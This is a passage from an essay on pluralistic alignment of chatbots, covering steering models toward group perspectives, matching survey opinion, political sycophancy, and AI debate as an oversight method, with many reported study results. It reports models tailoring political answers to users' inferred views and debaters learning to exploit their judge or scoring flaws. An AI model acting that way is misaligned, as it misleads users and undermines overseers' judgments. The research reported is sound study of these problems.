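A carers' organisation could also set up its own chatbot to answer from its members' point of view. This would be steerable pluralism, in which a model adopts a given perspective on request. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a model nobody can steer away from its trained outlook is of little use to people who don't share it.

The simplest way to steer a model is to describe the perspective in a prompt, perhaps with examples of what group members have said. A developer can also use a personalised reward model, a program that scores possible answers by how well they suit a particular person. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tested whether such programs could pick the answer that someone with stated values and tastes would prefer. Giving the best one a full profile of the person raised its accuracy from 42% to about 75%. When one answer matched the person's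 values and the other matched her preferred writing style, the programs tended to pick the one that matched her style. A carer who likes brief, confident answers might therefore get an answer in that style that conflicts with her values.

A third method gives each community its own component, and the system selects or combines their outputs. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if nobody built a component for a community, no later adjustment can restore that community. A developer building one for home carers would need a good record of what home carers think, which few developers are likely to have.

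### Answers that move but miss

A steered model may change its answers a great deal without getting any closer to the group. Wu and Bodhwani therefore compare its answers with those of real group members:

improvement = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers)

D is a distance between two sets of percentages. One common choice, total variation, is the share of answers that would have to change to make the two sets match. Suppose half of home carers most want a higher hourly rate and half most want pay for travel time. By default, a model picks the hourly rate 80% of the time, so its distance from the carers is 0.3. When told to answer as a home carer, the model always picks travel time, and the distance rises to 0.5. The improvement is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The instruction changed most of the answers, but it made the model present a divided group as if all its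 members agreed.

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, found caricature of this kind when they used four openly available models to simulate survey respondents. They created 300 respondents per country for each model and method, and compared the differences between countries with those in real surveys of values and personality. When they told the models only where a respondent was born and lived, the differences were 184% to 501% of their real size. When they gave each respondent a detailed profile instead, the differences were 14% to 59% of their real size. The profiles drew on one list of characteristics for all countries, which may partly explain the smaller differences.

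People who don't fit the usual picture of their group are especially hard to simulate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites earlier work in which models asked to write as someone with an unexpected combination of traits fell back on stereotypes. A model asked to write as a religious conservative who wants higher taxes might argue against them. A real person with those views is the sort who would say "that's not who we are", but a user who asked for a conservative's opinion wouldn't hear from her.

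### Models that revert to their default

Steering can also fail because a model returns to the view its developer trained it to favour. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) produced this failure deliberately. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained copies of three models to favour one side, then instructed them to answer from the other side.

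Before this training, the models could usually follow either instruction. As training continued, they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the instruction. Llama-3.1 almost completely lost the ability to answer from both sides on request. The models' ability to argue for the other side in their own words lasted somewhat longer, but it declined too.

Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models could still identify which answer belonged to which side, and mostly they couldn't. A small amount of extra training in matching answers to perspectives raised Llama's scores for both recognising and following perspectives to over 90%, while its default view stayed largely the same. Developers can therefore give a model a default view and still let users get other views from it, provided they check that it can follow other perspectives. The experiment trained each model on one side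 of one difference, whereas developers of commercial models have many aims, so its figures don't show how much steerability those models have lost. But a user would have trouble detecting the failure. Someone who asks what collectivists think because she doesn't know may accept an individualist answer labelled as collectivist.

An organisation that wants a chatbot to apply its policies faces the same risk. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) estimated how much weight the European Court of Human Rights gave to features such as delay and access to a lawyer in 1,000 decisions on the right to a fair trial. They then did the same for ten models deciding the same cases. Scores ran from −1, for weighting opposite to the court's, to 1, for weighting that matched it. Without guidance, the models scored between −0.21 and 0.84. A description of the court's weighting raised the lowest scorer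 to about 0.70 and made little difference to models that were already close.

The method largely failed on historical German credit decisions. Even with the lender's weighting in the prompt, none of the five models tested scored above 0.21. One reason was that the models did not give applicants' sex and foreign-worker status the weight that past decisions had. Matching those decisions more closely would have made the models more discriminatory. Some limits on steering are therefore desirable, but whoever sets them also decides which groups can have a chatbot that speaks for them.

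### Who asks for an opponent?

Where steering works, a tenant can ask a chatbot to argue as her landlord would, and a small charity can offer the public a chatbot advocate when it can't afford to employ a human one. Some evidence suggests that talking to artificial opponents is good for people. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes a study in which Democrats and Republicans spent five minutes learning about immigration from a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party, while a control group debated with a chatbot whether cats or dogs are better. Talking to the simulated partisan reduced animosity towards the other party.

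When a chatbot is steered to disagree with users, it may do so too politely for them to notice. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) gave chatbots a party identity and had them agree or disagree with the user. Most participants could tell whether the chatbot had agreed or disagreed with them, but they recognised disagreement less reliably, particularly when it came from a chatbot of their own party. The paper suggests that the chatbot's respectful tone may have disguised the disagreement.

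People also like these opponents less. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 British adults spent three to five minutes discussing subjects such as higher taxes on the rich with a model that took one side. Participants found the model more trustworthy, competent and satisfying when it shared their opinion. They also rated it more persuasive, yet they changed their minds more after talking to a model that disagreed. Some of that change may be statistical, because people who give a strong answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second. But *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) also reports that people trusted an opposing chatbot less and shifted their opinions more after talking to it. A company that uses satisfaction ratings to improve its chatbot would therefore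 tend to remove the disagreement.

In all these experiments, the researchers decided who would encounter an opposing view. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, instead let 293 American adults choose between two chatbots for checking political headlines. One relied on outlets such as the Guardian and MSNBC, the other on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Most liberals (89%) and most conservatives (64%) chose the chatbot that matched their politics, while 75% of moderates and more than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning one. Some participants may have chosen the outlets they thought most accurate rather than the ones they agreed with.

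In a companion experiment, He and colleagues had 412 people use both chatbots. Each chatbot changed people's trust in the headlines, and it made little difference how far its politics were from the user's. The chatbot with opposing politics could therefore have informed people even though most would not have chosen it.

Outside experiments, few users seem to ask a chatbot to oppose them or side with them. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) examined 4.30 million conversations from public collections and found political content in 3.9%. In these, people asked for information or help with documents far more often than they expressed opinions or argued. The collections are not a representative sample of users, but they suggest that most people who raise politics take whatever perspective the chatbot gives by default.

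### Agreement without asking

A chatbot's default answers may already depend on the user. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to tell it that the user held opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it eight questions on other topics. ChatGPT adapted its answers to the politics it had inferred, and sometimes recommended going to church. When it had no information about the user, its answers were most like those it gave to people with left-leaning opinions.

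Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated what users say they think from what a model assumes about them. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items about policy. Each prompt included a description of the user's political type, an opinion from the user, both or neither. A panel of three models, two of them also among the 13, scored each answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Some models shifted more in response to the opinion, and others shifted more in response to the description alone. Responding to the description alone requires a stereotype about what such a person would want to hear. When a prompt included both, the shift was usually smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts.

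The researchers also gave five of the models a political persona. This changed the models' starting positions but had limited effect on how far they moved towards the user. A progressive who asks a chatbot to play a conservative may therefore get a milder version than a conservative user would. A real opponent's supporters would notice if he softened his case for each listener, but nobody compares the chatbot's answers to different users.

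Personalisation need not have this effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* reports that memory profiles often made models agree with users more, but that information about the user did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1. The paper recommends that models recognise a user's political views and introduce alternatives where appropriate. A chatbot that remembers that a user attends union meetings could find the employers' argument she is least likely to have heard.

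### One view per answer

A developer could ignore the user's opinions and match the public's instead, which is the aim of distributional pluralism. For a question x, an answer y and a population G, the condition is:

P(model answers y to x) ≈ share of G that answers y to x

This suits a researcher testing a questionnaire on a thousand simulated people, because she reads all the answers together, while an ordinary user reads only the answer she gets. Suppose 60% of people hold one view on a question, 30% hold a second and 10% hold a third, and 1,000 users each ask about it once.

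| Model | Users who read the 60% view | Users who read the 30% view | Users who read the 10% view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples views faithfully | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Always gives the majority view | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets out every view | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first model matches the population exactly, but each answer gives the user only one view. A user who asks one question has a 10% chance of seeing the smallest group's view. If she asks five independent questions that each divide people in the same way, she has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of seeing a 10% view at least once. She would need to ask 22 such questions to raise that chance to 90%. A model that always gives the majority view would never show her a minority one.

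Sampling does have an advantage for users as a group. If 1,000 people each receive one of three answers and then talk to each other, they may supply the disagreement that was missing from their conversations with the chatbot. With the majority-only model, they would all have received the same answer. But this works only if they discuss the subject, and a user who received the 10% view might mistake it for the most common one. If a model knew how common each view was, it could avoid both problems by giving all three with their percentages.

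### How closely models match surveys

The percentages usually come from opinion polls. OpinionQA (2023) was an early set of poll questions for comparing models' answers with those of groups of Americans, and other sets now cover countries around the world. But polls ask fixed questions, and Sorensen and colleagues point out that for many open-ended questions, nobody knows how often people would give each answer.

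Even on fixed questions, the match can be poor. Chae and colleagues got some of their best results on the values survey by using detailed profiles with the model Qwen3.5-27B. Those answers still differed from the real ones by an average of about 16% of the scale's length, or roughly a point and a half on a scale from 1 to 10. The same setup preserved only 27% of the real divergence between countries. Someone who wanted to know what Indians or Kenyans thought would usually have done better to ignore the simulations and use the average of all six countries, which had about 9% of the models' typical error. These were fairly small models answering six questions in English, so the largest commercial models may do better.

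A good overall score can also hide the mistakes that matter most to minorities. In the 60/30/10 example, a model that answered 60/40/0 would have a total variation distance of only 0.1, but it would never give the smallest group's view. Wu and Bodhwani use a similar example to argue that researchers should report missing views separately. They also show how errors can cancel out. Suppose 80% of parents with babies want longer nursery hours and only 20% of parents with older children do, and the two groups are the same size. A model that reverses these figures is badly wrong about both groups but still gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right.

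### From varied answers to longer ones

Training seems to have moved some models away from distributional pluralism and towards Overton pluralism. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the base version of Llama 2 with the version its developer trained as a chat assistant. Each version answered 434 controversial yes-or-no questions five times. The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its answers to the same question often differed. The chat model mostly presented both sides and did so consistently. Its answers averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model.

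Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model had lost useful information. When a base answer contained something that the chat answer lacked, GPT-4 usually rated the base answer as unhelpful. They concluded that training had mostly removed poor material and gathered the rest into one response. That would be a clear improvement for a user who asks once. But GPT-4 is itself a trained assistant and may undervalue the kinds of answer that training removes. An answer can also present both sides of a yes-or-no question and still omit a third position.

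Later experiments suggest that the improvement depends on the question and on what developers reward. Peter and colleagues found that post-training removed whole topics from answers about climate change, though the researchers asked the models for the best solution, which invites a single view. Dierking and colleagues found that training on one-sided multiple-choice answers made models' free-form answers one-sided too. Neither study repeated Lake and colleagues' test.

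Dierking and colleagues also explain how training can turn a slight preference into near-unanimity. Suppose a reward model scores one view slightly higher than another because a small majority of raters preferred it. In a standard form of training:

new odds of the preferred view = old odds × exp(β × difference in reward)

The number β is larger when training lets the model move further from its original behaviour. If the two views start out equally likely and β times the difference is 4, the odds become about 55 to 1. The model then gives the preferred view 98% of the time.

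They propose a penalty that pulls the model towards a mix of views the developer has chosen. The best mix is then a compromise, in which each view's share is proportional to:

(share under ordinary training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

α runs from 0, where the target has no effect, to 1, where the model matches it exactly. Suppose ordinary training leads the model to express one view 98% of the time and another 2%, and the target is 60% and 40%. With α at one half, the result is about 90% and 10%, so the less favoured view is still well below its target. In a preliminary test on one small model, the method moved the mix of views closer to the target while training rewarded the model for something else.

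### Whose opinions, and who shaped them

Someone still has to choose which group the chatbot should match. For a question about home carers' pay, that could be all adults, the chatbot's users or home carers themselves. Most adults have never done the job, and the users are whoever signed up. If the question is what carers want, the chatbot should match carers, because under Saward's test the people a claim describes decide whether to accept or reject it. But if the question is what carers should earn, the people who receive care and the taxpayers who fund it also have a stake.

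Matching the views of a narrower group takes more data on that group than most surveys contain. If three people in a random sample of 30 carers hold a view, the true share among all carers could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. A model that matched the survey's 10% exactly might still be far from the true figure.

Chatbots may also have influenced the opinions that a survey records. Suppose that every year 5% of people adopt whatever view their chatbot gives them, and everyone else keeps the view they had. If opinion is split 60/30/10, a chatbot that samples views in those proportions leaves the shares unchanged on average. One that always gives the majority view changes them to about 76/18/6 after ten years. If a developer then surveys the public and matches its model to the new figures, the model will get a perfect score while preserving a shift that an earlier chatbot caused.

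The 5% is invented, and the real figure may be much lower. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed opinions, although one open conversation changed them considerably in the short term. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that a personalised model might both persuade its user and shift towards her views, forming an echo chamber around one person. A survey of such users would record opinions that they and their chatbots had produced together.

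The circularity would be worse if developers took their targets from simulated respondents, which some researchers already use because they are cheap. Surveys from before chatbots existed would avoid the problem, but they go out of date and can't cover new issues. They wouldn't capture opinion free of influence either, since parties, newspapers and unions had already influenced the people who answered. On the constructivist view, no such opinion exists, and what matters is whether rivals could contest the influences on people's opinions. A developer could help them by publishing which survey it used, when people answered it and how many carers took part. A carers' union could then dispute the figures in public, even though it could not see the answers the model gave to individual users.

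## Does a debate between AI systems restore the contest?

A chatbot that matched public opinion perfectly would still answer without a rival to challenge it. A developer could try to provide one by having a second AI system argue against the first one's answer.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who decides which is right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, whether or not it is correct. Consultancy is a pessimistic version of an ordinary chatbot conversation, because most chatbots are meant to give the right answer.

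### The rules of the game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems asked where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who heard only "Bali" might not have thought about the passport.

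The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep inventing statements that fit the facts, while the opponent only needs to expose one that doesn't. Suppose a system claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't check the total, but she can ask for the count in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The system then splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds the dispute is over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

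In the mathematical version of the game, perfect debaters can lead a judge who makes only quick calculations to the right answer on any problem in a very large class called PSPACE. With only one system to judge, she can reach the right answer only on problems whose solutions are quick to check. In a small test without language, Irving and colleagues also had a program recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when an honest system and a dishonest one took turns choosing them.

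Political disagreements rarely narrow to one checkable fact. Someone deciding about the minimum wage has to weigh jobs, prices and what workers deserve, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a debate may handle such weighing badly because it follows one line of argument. Their ideal debate is nearly the opposite of Overton pluralism, because nobody lists all the considerations and a system that switches to a new argument loses. They also say that someone can easily believe debate can tell a cat from a dog and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) likewise raised the question of whether debate's central claim holds beyond easily fact-checked statements.

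Irving and colleagues designed debate as a way to train AI systems, and a system trained this way can answer without showing the user a debate. The debates may have improved its answer, but the user still reads only one account. She sees a contest only if somebody runs the debate while she watches.

Early experiments showed that debate can help when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Julian Michael and colleagues found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that people who could not see the source text judged more accurately with debate than with consultancy. Human debaters and advisers stood in for AI systems in that study. When Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), weaker AI judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges up to 88%. *Training Language Models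 to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges did better when the debater had trained by arguing against itself. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

### Two advisers or one

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people had already taken sides. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. One of the claims was that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical masks at blocking bacteria and viruses.

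Each judge first said whether she thought a claim was true and how confident she was. She then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing for opposite answers or one copy arguing for an assigned answer. Both formats lasted three rounds, and the models could cite scientific sources. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each format.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
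|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both judges with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues highlight debate's 15.2-point advantage over a single adviser among mainstream judges, but about half of that comes from the single adviser making these judges worse. Among sceptics, the advantage was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

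The single adviser's average combines two opposite effects. Judges' accuracy rose from 61.9% to 83.9% when the adviser argued for the correct answer and fell from 60.9% to 37.4% when it argued for the wrong one. Of the judges who started with the right answer and then heard the adviser argue for a wrong one, 49.3% still had the right answer at the end.

So people did better with a correct adviser than with a debate. On these figures, a single adviser that was right about 70% of the time would have matched debate's 70.1%. Current chatbots are surely right about masks more often than that, so on plain factual questions users might learn more from one good chatbot than from a debate in which a skilful opponent argues for a falsehood. The case for debate is stronger when users can't tell in advance whether their adviser is reliable.

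Debate also gave judges a more realistic sense of how much they knew. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and whether she was right. Lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after talking to the single adviser. Somebody who always said she was 50% sure would score 0.25, which is worse than the judges did after debates but better than they did after talking to the adviser.

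Debate corrected only a third of the people who were confident and wrong, compared with about six in ten of those who were wrong but unsure. Committed partisans are probably more like the confident group.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and had each person judge only one session. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

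This result is encouraging but less decisive than it looks. The people who judged debates started out below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. They finished about nine points ahead of the people who had a single adviser, but the percentages imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people, too few to rule out luck.

The same debates did little for weaker AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models could often answer correctly without a debate, so a debate had little to add. Rahman and colleagues got better results from AI judges. When they gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and beliefs of their human judges, it reached 78.5% after debates, compared with 70.1% for the humans. A company that wanted an AI judge to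 read debates for busy users would therefore have to test that judge on the kind of question being debated.

Rhetorical tricks can sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective puzzles. Tricks such as jargon and padding moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

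### Judging in groups

Carro and colleagues also combined several people's verdicts on a debate. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and giving more weight to confident judges raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

More worryingly, in panels made of copies of one AI model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers told some judges to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one, let them read a debate, and then had them discuss it. In three-judge panels, 25.8% of minority judges with the right answer gave it up, while 17.7% of those with the wrong answer corrected it. In seven-judge panels, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Wrong positions may therefore be more persuasive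 in uniform panels, even when the judges who hold the right answer are more confident.

In panels that mixed models from different companies, the imbalance reversed. With seven judges, 11.1% of the minority gave up a right answer and 27.8% corrected a wrong one. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models. The judges with false beliefs may also have followed their instructions more rigidly, which would make wrong answers look more persuasive than they are. Still, a developer has some reason to avoid a jury of seven copies of its own model.

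The human voting results suggest a drawback of private conversation. People can pool their verdicts only if they have all seen the same debate. A user who watches a debate alone has a single vote and cannot learn how others judged it.

### When no answer is correct

These experiments scored judges against known answers. Some political claims can be checked in the same way. For example, a debate might help a user find out whether most working parents in a survey favoured longer nursery hours. But there is no answer key for whether the government should pay for those hours.

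Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested debate on 145 questions without correct answers. Most were moral dilemmas, and others were contested questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models debated each other, a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates, and no people took part. Since nobody could measure accuracy, the researchers counted how often each debater won and had another model compare the quality of the arguments.

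Which side won depended mostly on the question. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, the judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing, compared with about 58% expected from coin tosses. This may be because one side usually had the better case or because the judge started with a view and kept it, but win counts are not enough to tell which.

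The debaters also won more often when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand. Mill might have expected this, since he wanted people to hear arguments from those who believe them. A more mundane explanation is that language models tend to share opinions, so a debater defending its usual view was often defending the judge's view too. However, the model that compared the arguments' quality preferred those that went against the debater's usual view, finding them clearer and more relevant.

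Debaters that could choose a side often switched to the judge's when the researchers told them beforehand that the judge's values conflicted with their usual answer. They rarely abandoned that answer without a description of the judge. A user who wants to hear an opposing case wouldn't get one from a debater that adopts her view, so a political debate would need to assign the sides. It would also need simultaneous statements or a second debate in reverse order, because the debater who spoke second had a clear advantage.

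A political debate might still help a reader by making her less hostile, even if it doesn't lead her to a correct answer. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports that people who argued for their own side against an AI opponent softened their position and came to see their opponents more favourably. Compared with people who wrote an essay without an AI partner, their positions softened by 0.43 standard deviations more, and their views of opponents improved by 0.33 standard deviations more. Their views on three other issues didn't change. But a softer position isn't always a better one. A home carer who has heard the best arguments against paying for travel time can still have good reason to be angry.

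A more useful measure is whether the reader ends up with a more accurate picture of other people. In the experiment in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, participants talked to a chatbot and then estimated how far Democrats and Republicans would agree with a statement of their own position. Researchers can compare estimates like these with survey results. They could also ask a reader to write the case for the side she rejects and have people who hold that view grade it, so that the people she describes have a say in whether she has understood them.

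Another test is whether the user's opinion depends on incidental details of presentation. If swapping the order of two arguments changes readers' conclusions, the debate has not helped them much. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, and they consider a debate a failure if that opinion still swings back and forth with the last statements. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) uses a similar approach to track whether AI systems change their positions as they argue about political and social issues, but a user needs to track her own position.

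### One model on both sides

Rahman and colleagues used two copies of the same model in their debates, as did Carro and colleagues in 2026. Irving and colleagues suggested training the same model on both sides, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Copies are equally skilled, but they also share blind spots. For example, two copies of a model that Peter and colleagues tested could debate whether to tackle homelessness with retraining or a basic income without either mentioning landlords.

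Shared opinions can also survive a debate. *Bias in the Mirror* (2024) cites work by Taubenfeld and colleagues, who simulated political debates between AI agents and found that the models' biases still affected the outcome. If a model argues better for one side, a copy assigned to the other side will be a weaker advocate. Chong and Druckman's framing experiments suggest that a weak reply can leave a side worse off than no reply.

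Debate comes closer than a list of viewpoints to supplying an independent motive to object, because under Irving and colleagues' rules, training rewards a system for finding fault with its opponent. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues trained their debaters this way. They only instructed them to argue. Some researchers have now used debate in training, with mixed effects. Carro and colleagues cite two results from 2026. In one, debate training reduced models' tendency to exploit flaws in how they were scored. In the other, it improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

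Even an AI system trained to debate has no goal beyond winning the judge's verdict. Unlike a carers' union, it loses nothing by misdescribing carers unless its opponent notices the error and the judge counts it against the system.

The company also chooses what the systems debate. A debate about whether the minimum wage should rise may never cover the hours that employers refuse to count as work. In Irving and colleagues' original design, the debaters have a little more freedom because they choose their own answers and can argue that nobody knows enough to decide, but somebody else still sets the question.

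Usually only the user sees the debate. If the system arguing for carers makes a poor case, carers don't hear it and can't complain. A company could fairly easily improve this by running debates on common political questions without a user and publishing the transcripts. Unions and employers could then say where their side was argued badly. Ordinary conversations are harder to publish because they contain people's private information.

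### Models from rival companies

Using models from different developers would remove some of the shared blind spots. The simplest way to do this is to show their answers side by side. Chatbot Arena, a website for ranking language models, has let visitors ask two models the same question at once and vote for the answer they prefer. A consumer product could do the same with political questions, and users would notice differences they hadn't known to look for.

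Side-by-side answers let users compare two companies' models, but neither model responds to the other. Models from different companies also often resemble each other, so both answers may omit the same thing. A product could ask each model what the other's answer left out. That would take four responses instead of two and give the user something closer to a reply. But if people then voted for their favourite answer, the companies would learn to produce answers that people like, even if those answers didn't expose a competitor's mistakes.

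Competition might help users even if the models never argue. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) adapted the theory behind the prosecutor example to companies that each want to influence a user's decision. They asked when the user would do as well as with a perfectly aligned model, one that cared only about her interests.

Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that company A gains 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its drug and loses 0.2 when she prescribes company B's, and that the reverse is true of B. The gains and losses cancel out, so the average of the two companies' interests is exactly the doctor's interest.

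The general condition is that some weighted mix of the companies' interests comes close to the user's:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here a is the user's action, y is the true state of the world, u is her payoff, and U₁ to Uₖ are the companies' payoffs. The weights w₁ to wₖ can't be negative, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error for any action in any state.

In one version of the model, the companies first fix how their systems will behave. The user evaluates them all and then uses only the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that once no company can gain by changing its system, the user's expected payoff satisfies:

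user's payoff ≥ payoff with a perfectly aligned model − 2ε

The two drug companies can illustrate the proof. Suppose the doctor is getting less than a perfectly aligned model would give her. Either company could win her over by offering that model. If neither does, each must like the present outcome at least as much as the ideal one. But her interest is the average of theirs, so an outcome that is worse for her must be worse for at least one of them. She must therefore be getting at least as much as a perfectly aligned model would give her.

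This result depends on the doctor having somewhere else to go, and doesn't require anybody to expose a lie. A debate inside one company's product leaves out this function of rivalry.

However, its conditions are hard to meet in politics. The user has to know which system serves her best. A doctor may learn this from her patients' recoveries, but someone who asks about nursery policy gets no such feedback. The companies' biases also have to cancel out. If the best treatment were an old drug that neither company sold, both would steer the doctor away from it and the guarantee would weaken. Most chatbots share a political lean, which creates the same problem because adding more models that lean the same way doesn't offset it.

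Collina and colleagues tested the cancelling condition with opinion polls and found that a weighted mix of language models' answers matched people's views better than any single model. When 100 differently instructed copies of a model rated films, the best weighted mix had over 70% less error than the best single copy, but a plain average did worse than that copy. So a reader who consults several chatbots and averages their answers may end up further from her own view than if she had relied on one well-chosen chatbot.

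The theory also assumes that the user's interests are settled before she starts. That assumption fits a doctor who wants her patients to live. But on the constructivist view, a working parent may discover what she wants partly by reading descriptions of working parents. If one chatbot leads her to value longer nursery hours and another leads her to value parental leave, each may serve the preferences it helped to create, and the theorem can't show which left her better off.

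*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users who want different things. When companies can offer each user a different system, competition can serve everyone nearly as well as an aligned model that knew only what all the companies know. But if each company has to offer everybody the same public system, the same basic condition is not enough. In one case constructed in the paper, users learn essentially nothing, because a company may withhold information that would help one user in order to stop another from acting on it.

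The personalised version is a problem for anyone who wants claims about groups to be public. Each user sees only the systems offered to her, so a union could not check what the companies tell everybody else. The public version lets outsiders inspect the system but needs stronger conditions to protect users. One is that every company's interests are close to a weighted mix of the users' interests. In tests on polling data, errors in meeting this condition were about 40% larger than for the basic condition.

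### Who would read a debate?

The people in these experiments had good reasons to pay attention. Rahman and colleagues' judges spent about 11 minutes on each claim. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus a bonus for the right verdict, and made participants wait a minimum time before moving to the next statement. They still excluded 31 of 400 people for reading too fast or failing a check on the story.

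Length may not be the main obstacle. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment limited debaters to 100 words a turn, so a full debate ran to at most 600 words. In Lake and colleagues' study, the Llama 2 chat model averaged 412 words on controversial questions. A short debate is therefore about 50% longer than an answer people already receive. The extra computing would be modest if a company ran debates only on political questions, which are a small share of conversations.

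A debate leaves the user to decide, but someone who asks what home carers want is usually hoping for an answer. If debates were optional, the people who opened them would probably be those who already doubted the chatbot's answer. In an experiment by He and colleagues, most liberals and most conservatives chose the fact-checking chatbot that shared their politics, so many users might never open a debate.

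As a compromise, the chatbot could print one strong objection from another company's model under its answer, with a link to the rest of the debate. A hundred words on carers' unpaid travel would take less than a minute to read. They would reach people who would never have opened a debate, but only if the second model had enough information about carers to include the subject.
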